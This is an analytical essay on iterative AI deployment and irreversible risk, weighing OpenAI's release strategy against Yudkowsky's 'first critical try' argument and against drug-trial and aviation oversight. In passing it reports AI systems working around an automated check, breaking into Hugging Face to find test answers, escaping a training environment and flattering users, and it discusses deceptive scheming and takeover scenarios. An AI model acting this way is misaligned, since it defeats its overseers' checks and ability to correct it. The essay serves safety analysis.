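The sociologist James Short (1990) reviewed the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* and set out its reasoning. Nobody can be sure in advance what a new technology will do. Safety and danger also come from the same things, so a government that bans something harmful loses whatever protection that thing provided. Finally, a system stays stable only if its parts take risks, because a system that protects every part from failure cannot adapt to new dangers. Startups fit this last principle well. When one fails, its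 founders lose a few months, other founders learn something, and the economy carries on.

Wildavsky wanted governments to judge a technology by its net benefit rather than demand that it do no harm. One of his examples was American liability law. As courts made it easier to win damages without proving negligence, doctors ordered unnecessary tests and companies kept new products off the market. He thought the costs were huge and the gain in safety was very small.

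Short found much of this persuasive but thought Wildavsky took it too far. Wildavsky had argued that new technologies must do more good than harm, since society keeps getting safer as they arrive. Short replied that scientists had discovered many of the "new" hazards through careful monitoring, and that governments had often set up that monitoring because they anticipated trouble. He also doubted that companies' short-term interests would lead them to trial and error that makes everyone safer. He added that the people who suffer from an error are often not those who gain from the trial. He thought experience teaches little without good theory, and the Camuffo trials suggested the same about startups.

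According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will change and know what to do about it. People can do neither very well with powerful AI, so this rule favours trial and error. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2023, when it wrote that planning in a vacuum was very difficult.

But the principle about risk-taking parts works only if a part can fail without bringing down the whole. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". With powerful AI, people might need this foresight because they could not recover from a mistake, yet have little of it because the technology is new.

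### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In the classic economic analysis of irreversible decisions, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness before anyone knows how much people will value it later.

Suppose, for example, that a government can gain $10 million by developing a valley now. If left wild, the valley will turn out to be worth either $18 million or nothing, with equal chances. That averages $9 million, so the government should develop. But suppose it can wait a few years and find out what the wild valley is worth, although developing it that late would bring in only $8 million. It would then keep the valley wild if it is worth $18 million and develop it for $8 million if it is worth nothing, which averages $13 million. Waiting is now the better choice, even for a government that isn't averse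 to risk.

If the government waited but learned nothing, its best result would be $9 million, so the information is worth $4 million. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

This argument supports delaying a dangerous AI system only if the developer learns something during the delay. OpenAI believes it learns too little in private. A release that it can withdraw brings information without committing anyone for good, while publishing a model's weights is closer to a permanent commitment. The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible. If a government makes companies spend heavily on safeguards and the danger turns out to be small, the companies can't recover the money.

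David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, was concerned with technologies that become hard to change gradually. His best-known claim, from a 1980 book and quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), is that people can easily control a technology early on but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they see the harms, "control has become costly and slow".

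Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time the problems were obvious, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

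Collingridge did not expect anyone to get better at prediction, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. He considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon repair that damage. Decisions at a web startup come close to fitting this description. Genus and Stirling list his other suggestions, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

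OpenAI's models meet Collingridge's standard much better than their effects do. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it could not have undone the effects of launching ChatGPT, such as the rush of investment, the new rivals and the new habits of hundreds of millions of people. General-purpose AI has two features that make risks harder to manage, according to the legal analysis *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Its risks depend heavily on how people and governments respond to it, and its abilities are broad and poorly defined.

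Croy found a gap in Collingridge's advice. Making a technology easy to correct takes money and time, and developers have to decide how much to spend before they know how bad the mistakes will be. They cannot decide sensibly without some ability to predict, which Collingridge said they lack. Croy also thought that people in a hurry, such as those racing to the moon or looking for a cure for AIDS, may reasonably choose a less flexible path. AI developers who think they are in a race could make the same argument.

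In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) rejected trial and error for the worst failures because they leave "no opportunity to learn from errors." He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. He called a world war or a terrible epidemic endurable because humanity recovers from it, even though it is global. He called a risk terminal if it destroys its victims or cripples them for good, and existential if it is also global.

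In Bostrom's terms, the harm alleged in the ChatGPT lawsuits was terminal for the people who died but endurable for society. He thought that people's attitudes to risk come from long experience of endurable disasters such as car accidents and Chernobyl, and that this experience is a poor guide to existential ones. He also warned that markets may provide too little protection against existential risks, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay.

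Bostrom's alternative was foresight, which can work well or fail badly, as the history of nuclear weapons shows. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which later proved physically impossible. But according to Nielsen (2026) in *Which Future?*, American designers expected their 1954 Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. The designers misjudged the yield even though they had far better theories about bombs than anyone has about advanced AI.

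Bostrom's rule is strictly true of the existential failure itself, but it doesn't settle whether people can prepare for that failure by learning from smaller failures, or how risky that would be.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer will eventually build a very powerful system that has a 20% chance of failing irrecoverably. Releasing ten weaker systems first and learning from them can cut that chance to 5%, but each release has its own small chance, *h*, of an irrecoverable failure. These numbers are invented.

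Humanity has to survive ten releases and then the final system, so its chance of survival is (1 − *h*)¹⁰ × 0.95.

| Plan | *h* for each release | Chance that the final system fails | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier releases | | 20% | 80% |
| Ten releases, lessons carry over | 0.1% | 5% | 94.1% |
| Ten releases, lessons carry over | 1.7% | 5% | 80% |
| Ten releases, lessons carry over | 2% | 5% | 77.6% |
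| Ten releases, lessons do not carry over | 0.1% | 20% | 79.2% |

If each release is very safe, the ten releases are well worth making. They stop being worthwhile when *h*, the risk from each release, reaches about 1.7%. A risk this small matters because the developer takes it ten times. If the lessons don't carry over to the final system, the releases only add danger.

When *h* is low, the lessons do not have to carry over very well. At 0.1%, the ten releases together add about one percentage point of risk, so they reduce the overall risk if they cut the final risk from 20% to anything below about 19.2%. OpenAI could therefore be right to release today's models even if most of the lessons are useless for a much stronger one. But trial and error could be better than the alternative and still be far from good enough, because the final system would still have almost a one in five chance of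 ending in disaster.

The calculation assumes that *h* stays the same, but OpenAI intends each system to be more capable than the last. If *h* instead starts at 0.01% and doubles with each release, it reaches 5.12% at the tenth, and the chance of survival is 85.6%. The last three releases account for almost nine-tenths of the added risk. If the developer learns the same amount from each release, it would have a better chance, 89.7%, by stopping after the eighth and going straight to the final system.

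Nobody can measure *h* by waiting for a failure, because the first one would end the experiment. A developer would need about 175 equally risky releases in a row without such a failure to be 95% confident that *h* was below the break-even point, so a short clean record is weak evidence. Developers therefore have to estimate *h* by understanding what a model can do and what would stop it.

OpenAI in effect claims that *h* is low for now and that the lessons carry over well, and it promises to hold back if *h* becomes too high. Its best-known critic mostly accepts that *h* is low for weak systems but thinks the final risk is far above 20% and that releases will do little to reduce it.

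### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned for many years about AI smarter than people. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a system intelligent enough to kill everyone. They can collect all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but a bad enough mistake with a system that dangerous would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

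He didn't think the problem was impossible. He wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. With unlimited retries, researchers would eventually work out what the textbook contains, as scientists usually do. He thought most of the danger came from having only one try.

He gave several reasons to expect that lessons from weak systems would fail on a strong one. Developers can only train and test a system safely while it is too weak to do serious harm, so its good behaviour has to carry over to untested conditions. A stronger system will also have options that weaker ones lacked, such as getting rid of its supervisors, and some problems may appear only once it has those options.

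One of those problems is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky guessed, while admitting he had little to go on, that this might appear about halfway through the natural sequence of alignment problems. If so, about half of the problems would not yet have appeared when developers first saw a model deceive them. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early in a laboratory, but this would work only if they could predict those problems, produce them in a realistic form, and find solutions that still worked on the stronger system.

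Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument for a wider audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They too wrote that the decisive step would differ from every earlier test, because developers can only run tests on AI that cannot yet kill everyone.

Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the subject in May in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where he used three historical failures, each to answer a different hope.

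The hope most relevant to OpenAI is that developers can repair a system after launch. Yudkowsky answered it with the example of Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in 1976. Engineers could update its software by radio, but in 1982 an update meant to help its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The probe could no longer receive updates, so nobody could correct the mistake. Any method of repair fails this way if the fault reaches the repair system itself. OpenAI's long-running model, which deliberately worked around an automated check, was a mild case because OpenAI could still suspend access to the model.

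Good tests and good theory do not guarantee success either. NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser had probably leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes over eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience of earlier probes and knew the physics well, but it could not reproduce that flight on the ground.

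Yudkowsky's last example was France in 1940. France had learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a hugely expensive chain of forts. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because it expected an army to cross so slowly that French troops could get there first. The Germans crossed quickly, and France fell. The invasion was gradual, in that one unit crossed after another, but France had no time to build new forts between one crossing and the next.

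This example raises a problem for the continuity premise that OpenAI's argument does not address. AI could improve in smooth steps and still outrun the people trying to correct it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described this as a matter of engineering control, where what matters is whether a system goes off course faster than people can notice and steer it back. OpenAI therefore needs the steps to be slow enough as well as small enough.

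### The replies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. In passages that a commenter quoted beneath Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano accused him of often blurring the claim that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thought people would learn a lot about alignment through trial and error, and could use fairly ordinary research and development methods.

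The same commenter quoted Sam Marks, another researcher, who expected AI systems to start deceiving people before they were any good at it. If he is right, developers will get some chances to catch the deception and improve their methods.

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay seems to settle part of this dispute. He says that earlier experience helps, and that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without it, but he claims that people will not learn enough. Several commenters concluded that the two sides disagree about how much people will learn, and one noted that the essay has no argument that could show how much. In the illustrative calculation, Yudkowsky might put the final risk at 95% and think that ten releases could cut it to 90%. With *h* at 0.1%, the releases would almost double the chance of survival, from 5% to 9.9%. Someone who believed this could value the lessons highly and still want nobody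 to build the final system.

His examples also can't show how likely failure is, because he chose them because they failed. NASA had never landed on Mars before Viking 1, which landed safely on the first attempt and worked for six years before the bad update. Another commenter pointed out that both sides in a war get only one try, and that one of them usually wins. Germany, for example, had only one try at getting around the Maginot Line, and its plan worked.

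In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might be poisoned and the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People have also got very difficult things, such as the moon landing, right the first time by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that developers may be unable to practise in this way.

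Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. He defines it as the point when AI first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if it tried. A single AI or a group of cooperating AIs might have this ability. Many AIs might also take power separately, without any plan, faster than people could stop them. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever gaining this advantage, by keeping power widely spread and defences strong.

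This partly supports Altman's argument that wide access stops power from concentrating. But Carlsmith warns that people might need an equally capable AI working on security to defend against an extremely capable AI hacker. The more they rely on some AIs to restrain others, the more they depend on the AIs not joining forces. Spreading AI widely could therefore make one kind of critical try less likely and another kind more likely. Carlsmith adds that people might not know when a critical try was happening.

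### Do lessons carry over from one model to the next?

OpenAI relies on the continuity premise, but Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that the company's own history is evidence against that premise. He named GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible cases in which AI suddenly gained new kinds of abilities. He thinks the most important changes are still to come, when a safeguard stops working or its failure becomes far more dangerous. He expects both to happen together quite often, because new abilities can cause both.

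He also argued that when a technology improves exponentially, anyone who waits for visible harm will act too late. If a risk doubles every six months and a safeguard takes two years to develop, a company that starts work when the risk first becomes noticeable will finish when the risk is 16 times as large.

MIRI's essay *The Problem* raises a more extreme possibility, that systems as generally capable as people will quickly lead to systems that far surpass them, which might leave no time for releases in between. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* was AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go is a favourable case for fast progress because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise without interacting with the real world.

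Some evidence supports OpenAI. In its 2025 post, the company reported that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in a model's work, including during the training of the next model. It had also used GPT-4 to help moderate content and o1's reasoning to improve o1's own alignment. At least some safety methods have therefore become more useful as models improved, but OpenAI said it had not yet proved that this would work for superintelligence.

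The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but the long-running model did not, so a lesson from the old models was wrong for the new one. OpenAI's new safeguards did well in its replays, but these used the same model, so they are not evidence that the safeguards will work on the next one.

A better test would be for a developer to apply one model's safeguards unchanged to the next model and count how many fail before anyone repairs them. Repeating this for every new model would show whether failures were becoming more or less common, and whether they came in bursts when a model gained a new ability. A burst would count against the continuity premise even if the models' test scores had risen smoothly.

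Even if the safeguards held through ten new models in a row, the true chance of failure at each step could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. That estimate applies to the eleventh step only if it is like the first ten, which Yudkowsky denies. He compares relying on the earlier results to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. A clear-thinking thief would return the ten dollars. Similarly, an AI that wanted power would have no reason to reveal this while people could still stop it.

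His comparison is strongest for AI that plans to deceive its developers, but many failures involve no such plan. OpenAI's flattering update did not hide its flattery, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. Another commenter on his essay argued that the central question is how often a failure of alignment produces an AI that schemes for power, because people may be able to survive other failures. Developers can learn about most dangers from ordinary use if scheming is rare or starts out clumsy, but if it is common and skilful from the start, a long run of good behaviour would be almost worthless as evidence.

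### Rivals and the cost of waiting

The illustrative calculation includes only one developer, but a release that teaches its developer something also affects everyone else building AI. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT's main effects were to start the rush into AI, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. These effects don't depend on whether AI progress is continuous.

He says releases can speed up competition in several ways. Rivals may copy some of a model's abilities by studying it or training on its answers. They also react to who seems to be ahead, and he found it bizarre how much the exact timing of the Chinese company DeepSeek's r1 release had mattered. Releases also set a precedent. If every company gets used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, it becomes harder for any one company to wait.

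This can outweigh what a developer learns. Suppose the ten releases are very safe and teach the developer all it hoped, but the excitement gives a careless rival an even chance of building the final system first. If the rival's version has a 40% chance of failing irrecoverably, the chance of survival falls from 94.1% to 76.7%. That is lower than the 80% chance with no releases, assuming the rival would have come second without them.

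The assumption about the rival may be wrong, since several companies had capable chatbots in 2022 and another of them might have started the rush soon afterwards. A release speeds up competition only to the extent that rivals would otherwise have moved later. OpenAI might reasonably think the difference was a matter of months. But the same reasoning weakens its claim to have given society extra time to adapt, since people would have seen the technology only a few months later without OpenAI's release.

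Waiting is also risky. Even Yudkowsky, who does not favor releasing AI, wrote in *AGI Ruin* that developers face a time limit. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the leaders all agreed to hold back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both computer chips and software stopped everywhere. A careful company that waits alone may leave a less careful developer to build the final system.

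Delay also deprives people of benefits, which was Wildavsky's main concern. OpenAI hopes that AI will lead to new medicines, and for someone who dies before a cure arrives, the delay is as irreversible as any accident. This is a strong reason to release AI that is useful and carries little risk of disaster. It is a much weaker reason to release a system that might cause an irrecoverable failure, since the people waiting for a cure would be among the victims.

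Waiting can also carry the same kind of risk as releasing. Suppose that other dangers, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1% chance each year of permanently destroying civilisation. Ten years of private research would then carry the same total risk as ten releases with *h* at 0.1%. If the research also cut the final risk to 5%, the chance of survival would be the same 94.1%. The better choice would be whichever let the developer learn more for the same risk.

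OpenAI has learned a lot from public releases about how people use and misuse AI, and private research would probably have missed much of it. But the failures of 2026, which are closer to the kind that could one day be irrecoverable, were discovered without a public release.

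## How can a developer keep learning from use when a failure might be permanent?

Like AI developers, drug companies and aircraft makers cannot learn everything in a laboratory, and their mistakes can kill people. Both industries learn from use under rules that limit the harm a mistake can do and let someone outside the company stop the work. For the rules AI developers set themselves, it matters whether the conditions for stopping are fixed in advance and whether an outsider can enforce them. The rules also need to cover use before release, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without having been released.

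### Drug trials

A company with a new drug first tests it on animals. In the United States, it then sends its plan for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to block the plan. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people and is meant to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 up to a few thousand. The company can apply to sell the drug only after phase 3.

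Each phase of a drug trial rules out rarer harms than the one before. If none of 30 volunteers suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 people, that upper limit falls to about 1%, and with 3,000 to about 0.1%. The company therefore avoids giving thousands of people a drug that might well hurt one in ten of them. But a harm that affects one person in 1,000 can go undetected in all three phases, and a harm at that rate would affect 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

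Before a large clinical trial begins, researchers write down when they will check the results and how strong the evidence must be to stop early. Without such a rule, repeated checks are misleading. If a drug does nothing and researchers check it five times by the usual 5% standard, they have about a 14% chance of seeing an effect at least once. Setting a rule in advance also keeps a company from deciding what counts as a bad result after seeing the results. OpenAI had no such rule for GPT-2 in 2019. It said that misuse might change its plans but didn't say how much misuse that would take.

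In many large drug trials, an independent committee of doctors and statisticians watches the results while the treating doctors do not know who is getting the drug. The committee usually only advises, but the FDA can halt the trial.

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives, and its monitoring board had two of them withdrawn in 1989. Of 755 patients taking those two drugs, 63 had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The drugs did reduce the irregular heartbeats doctors had been measuring, much as the flattering GPT-4o update improved users' ratings. The trial exposed the harm because it counted deaths and had a comparison group.

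Trials can still go badly wrong. In London in 2006, six healthy men received an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that had been safe in monkeys. Staff injected them about ten minutes apart, so all six had the drug before the first man's reaction was clear. All six suffered organ failure but survived. The monkey tests had not predicted the harm, and staff had not waited long enough between injections to see it. OpenAI also didn't wait long enough when it extended the GPT-4o update from a small trial to everyone in two days. Almost any trial would end before users developed a dependence on ChatGPT that takes months to build up.

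Drug trials meet several of the conditions that make early launches safe for startups. They expose few people at first, use a comparison group to help trace a harm to its cause, and enroll volunteers who consent and may leave. They cannot undo a death, so they limit how many people are at risk, which works because a drug mostly harms those who take it. But an AI agent that escapes a test can harm any number of people, even if only a few are testing it.

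### Aviation

A new type of airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. Regulators require that no single failure should destroy the aircraft, and that any combination of failures that could do so should be extremely improbable, which they take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't confirm that rate, because one aircraft would need roughly 114,000 years to fly that long. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts they have tested and the way backup systems take over when others fail.

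AI developers can't yet do this calculation because they can't divide a model into parts with known failure rates. OpenAI's plan to layer its safeguards resembles an aircraft's backup systems, but layers help much less when they fail together. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in 100. If their failures are independent, only one attack in a million gets past all three. But if one attack in 1,000 exploits a weakness all three share, about one in 1,000 gets through, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help.

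The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. The board can only make recommendations, but the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of a type or ground them all. Pilots and mechanics also report near misses confidentially to NASA, which looks for patterns. OpenAI lacked a comparable reporting system in the summer of 2026, when one team's warning signs did not reach the people who needed them. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but neither can order a model taken out of use.

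Aviation is weaker at setting a stopping rule in advance. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing changed the software. A second crash killed 157 people the following March, and the FAA grounded the plane three days later, after most other countries had done so. The agency could have grounded it earlier but was not required to.

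Aviation became safe partly by learning from accidents, but in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI developers can rely on the same process. They cite irreversible harm, rapid progress and competition. They also point out that an AI system might hide what it can do, a problem aviation doesn't have because an aircraft doesn't fly differently when an inspector is on board.

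### Waymo's freeways

The driverless taxi company Waymo had to reverse an expansion in November 2026. On the 11th, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

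California could restrict Waymo's freeway driving without having to decide whether its cars were safe overall. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but that average could easily have hidden a fault specific to freeways. An AI developer could similarly remove a model's internet access while leaving it in service for everything else, though this only helps with failures that stop once the access is removed.

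### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI sets out most of its limits in its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. The framework tracks AI abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI is looking for abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

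According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and novel, and its harm would be immediate or irreversible. The last criterion comes close to separating failures that a company can learn from after release from those it can't. But the criteria exclude an irreversible danger that nobody can yet measure. OpenAI's summary of the changes lists deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards only as "Research Categories", for which the company is still developing evaluations. A model would need these abilities to defeat the tests for other dangers.

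Each tracked category has two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model could open new routes, for example by helping an expert create a dangerous new biological weapon. In the self-improvement category, a model would be Critical if it could keep producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that speed, developers would have far less time to learn from one model before the next arrived.

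The framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, so a dangerous model can go without them if its rating is too low. This left a gap in July 2026. The Korean-language analysis *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델 Astra에 대한* (2026) notes that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, as High in cybersecurity. The stricter rule for development therefore did not apply to it. In August, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that monitoring was off during the test because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

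Astra became the first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra that month with stronger safeguards. So even the highest threshold sets conditions for release rather than banning it. Fortune reported that in the first version of the framework, OpenAI said it would release nothing above "medium risk". That rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the two versions may differ less than they seem to.

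OpenAI's leaders decide which safeguards are enough, but the staff who produce the assessments are harder to identify. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among other teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders in each area report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in separate areas are now responsible for the work.

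OpenAI says that before using the clause that lets it adjust its requirements to a less cautious rival, it would confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It says its safeguards would also stay more protective than the rival's. The clause makes some sense because caution achieves less once a danger already exists, but a second dangerous system can still add to the risk. The FDA does not relax its rules for one company because another has sold a dangerous drug. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of causing a permanent disaster, releasing the second raises the total risk from 1% to almost 2%.

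Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI had already begun to require monitoring during training, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research and internal use as well as release. These measures close much of the gap that the break-in exposed, if the monitoring works.

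### Release to vetted users

OpenAI can also release a dangerous ability to some people before others. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who prove their identity get help with defensive work with fewer refusals. Companies can apply for whole teams. The programme resembles an early phase of a drug trial because the group is small and OpenAI can cut off anyone who abuses the access. It also gives defenders a head start, which could have helped Hugging Face when commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack.

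Vetting protects against bad users, but not against a model that misbehaves when its users have good intentions, which was the problem at Hugging Face. OpenAI would also learn little from security professionals about other kinds of user. And OpenAI alone decides when to widen the group, whereas a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell to the public, however well the early phases of its trial went.

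### Limits agreed in advance

On 30 November 2026, in a post published by OpenAI, Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would apply to all leading developers. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. According to Constantin, they argued that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment.

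They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, about 2.08 here, and call it the loss. A better model scores lower on both.

Pachocki (2026) had made the case for this a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most AI techniques draw on the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a huge body of text, so developers should track progress at prediction. He published OpenAI's scores even though doing so would help competitors. Developers could agree not to pass a given score until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

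Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. Above all, he wanted to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it a poor basis for a limit by itself, because it doesn't measure what happens in the later stage of reinforcement learning, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He also said that loss is easy to game, and that a cap on it would push developers to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

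OpenAI's own scores support him. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in that time came from later training. GPT-5.2 would have stayed within a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score. Scores also depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces, so it is hard to compare them across companies. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful, and so does Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called it a natural one to set limits around. Its one advantage over tests of a finished model is that developers can forecast it and so apply a limit before training.

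In principle, the proposal would have developers seek permission in advance instead of learning by release, but only at the limits. Below each limit, they would keep releasing models and learning from them, and they would need those lessons to show that their safeguards were ready for the next stage. Drug companies similarly learn within each phase of trials and seek approval between phases. The proposal would still rely on the continuity premise, though Pachocki and Altman partly avoid this because their first test is whether people can still monitor what models do, and a developer can check that on the new model itself.

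For now, "permission" is too strong a word, because the proposal names nobody who could refuse it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, dismissed OpenAI's post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a limit that could never be loosened would be a ban. But if companies decide for themselves when to loosen a limit, it will be hard to distinguish that limit from a forecast of what they were going to build anyway.

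### Who could say no

| Arrangement | Is the stopping rule fixed beforehand? | Can an outsider enforce it? | Does it cover use before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Yes, in most large trials | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation | Standards for approval are; grounding is a judgement | Yes | Yes, test flights need permission |
| Waymo in California | Mostly a judgement | Yes | Yes, road tests need permits |
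| Preparedness Framework | Thresholds are; "sufficient" safeguards are a judgement | Barely | For Critical models; newer monitoring rules go further |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | For users' conduct, not the model's | No | No |
| November 30 proposal | Not yet | Not yet | Yes, if the limits apply to training |

OpenAI's rivals have similar weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so developers could improve a good deal by adopting what others already do.

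These scores measure what companies had promised in writing by 2025, and a company may behave better or worse than it promises. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model fell short in alignment tests, though no outsider could have forced the company to do so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' safety practices often conflict with established risk management. It separates problems that experts do not yet know how to solve from those where companies have not done what experts agree on. Experts do not yet know how to calculate the chance of an AI disaster, as aircraft engineers do for planes, but they do know how to let an outsider halt a test.

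The law has begun to provide some enforcement. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and they can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. That is a thousandth of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Because the fine is for breaking a company's own promises, it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Regulation has had a better effect on which risks OpenAI covers. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations, includes harmful manipulation and loss of control.

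OpenAI and five other companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, Reuters reported, under voluntary commitments to the White House. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own stopping rule, but would have no power to stop the company.
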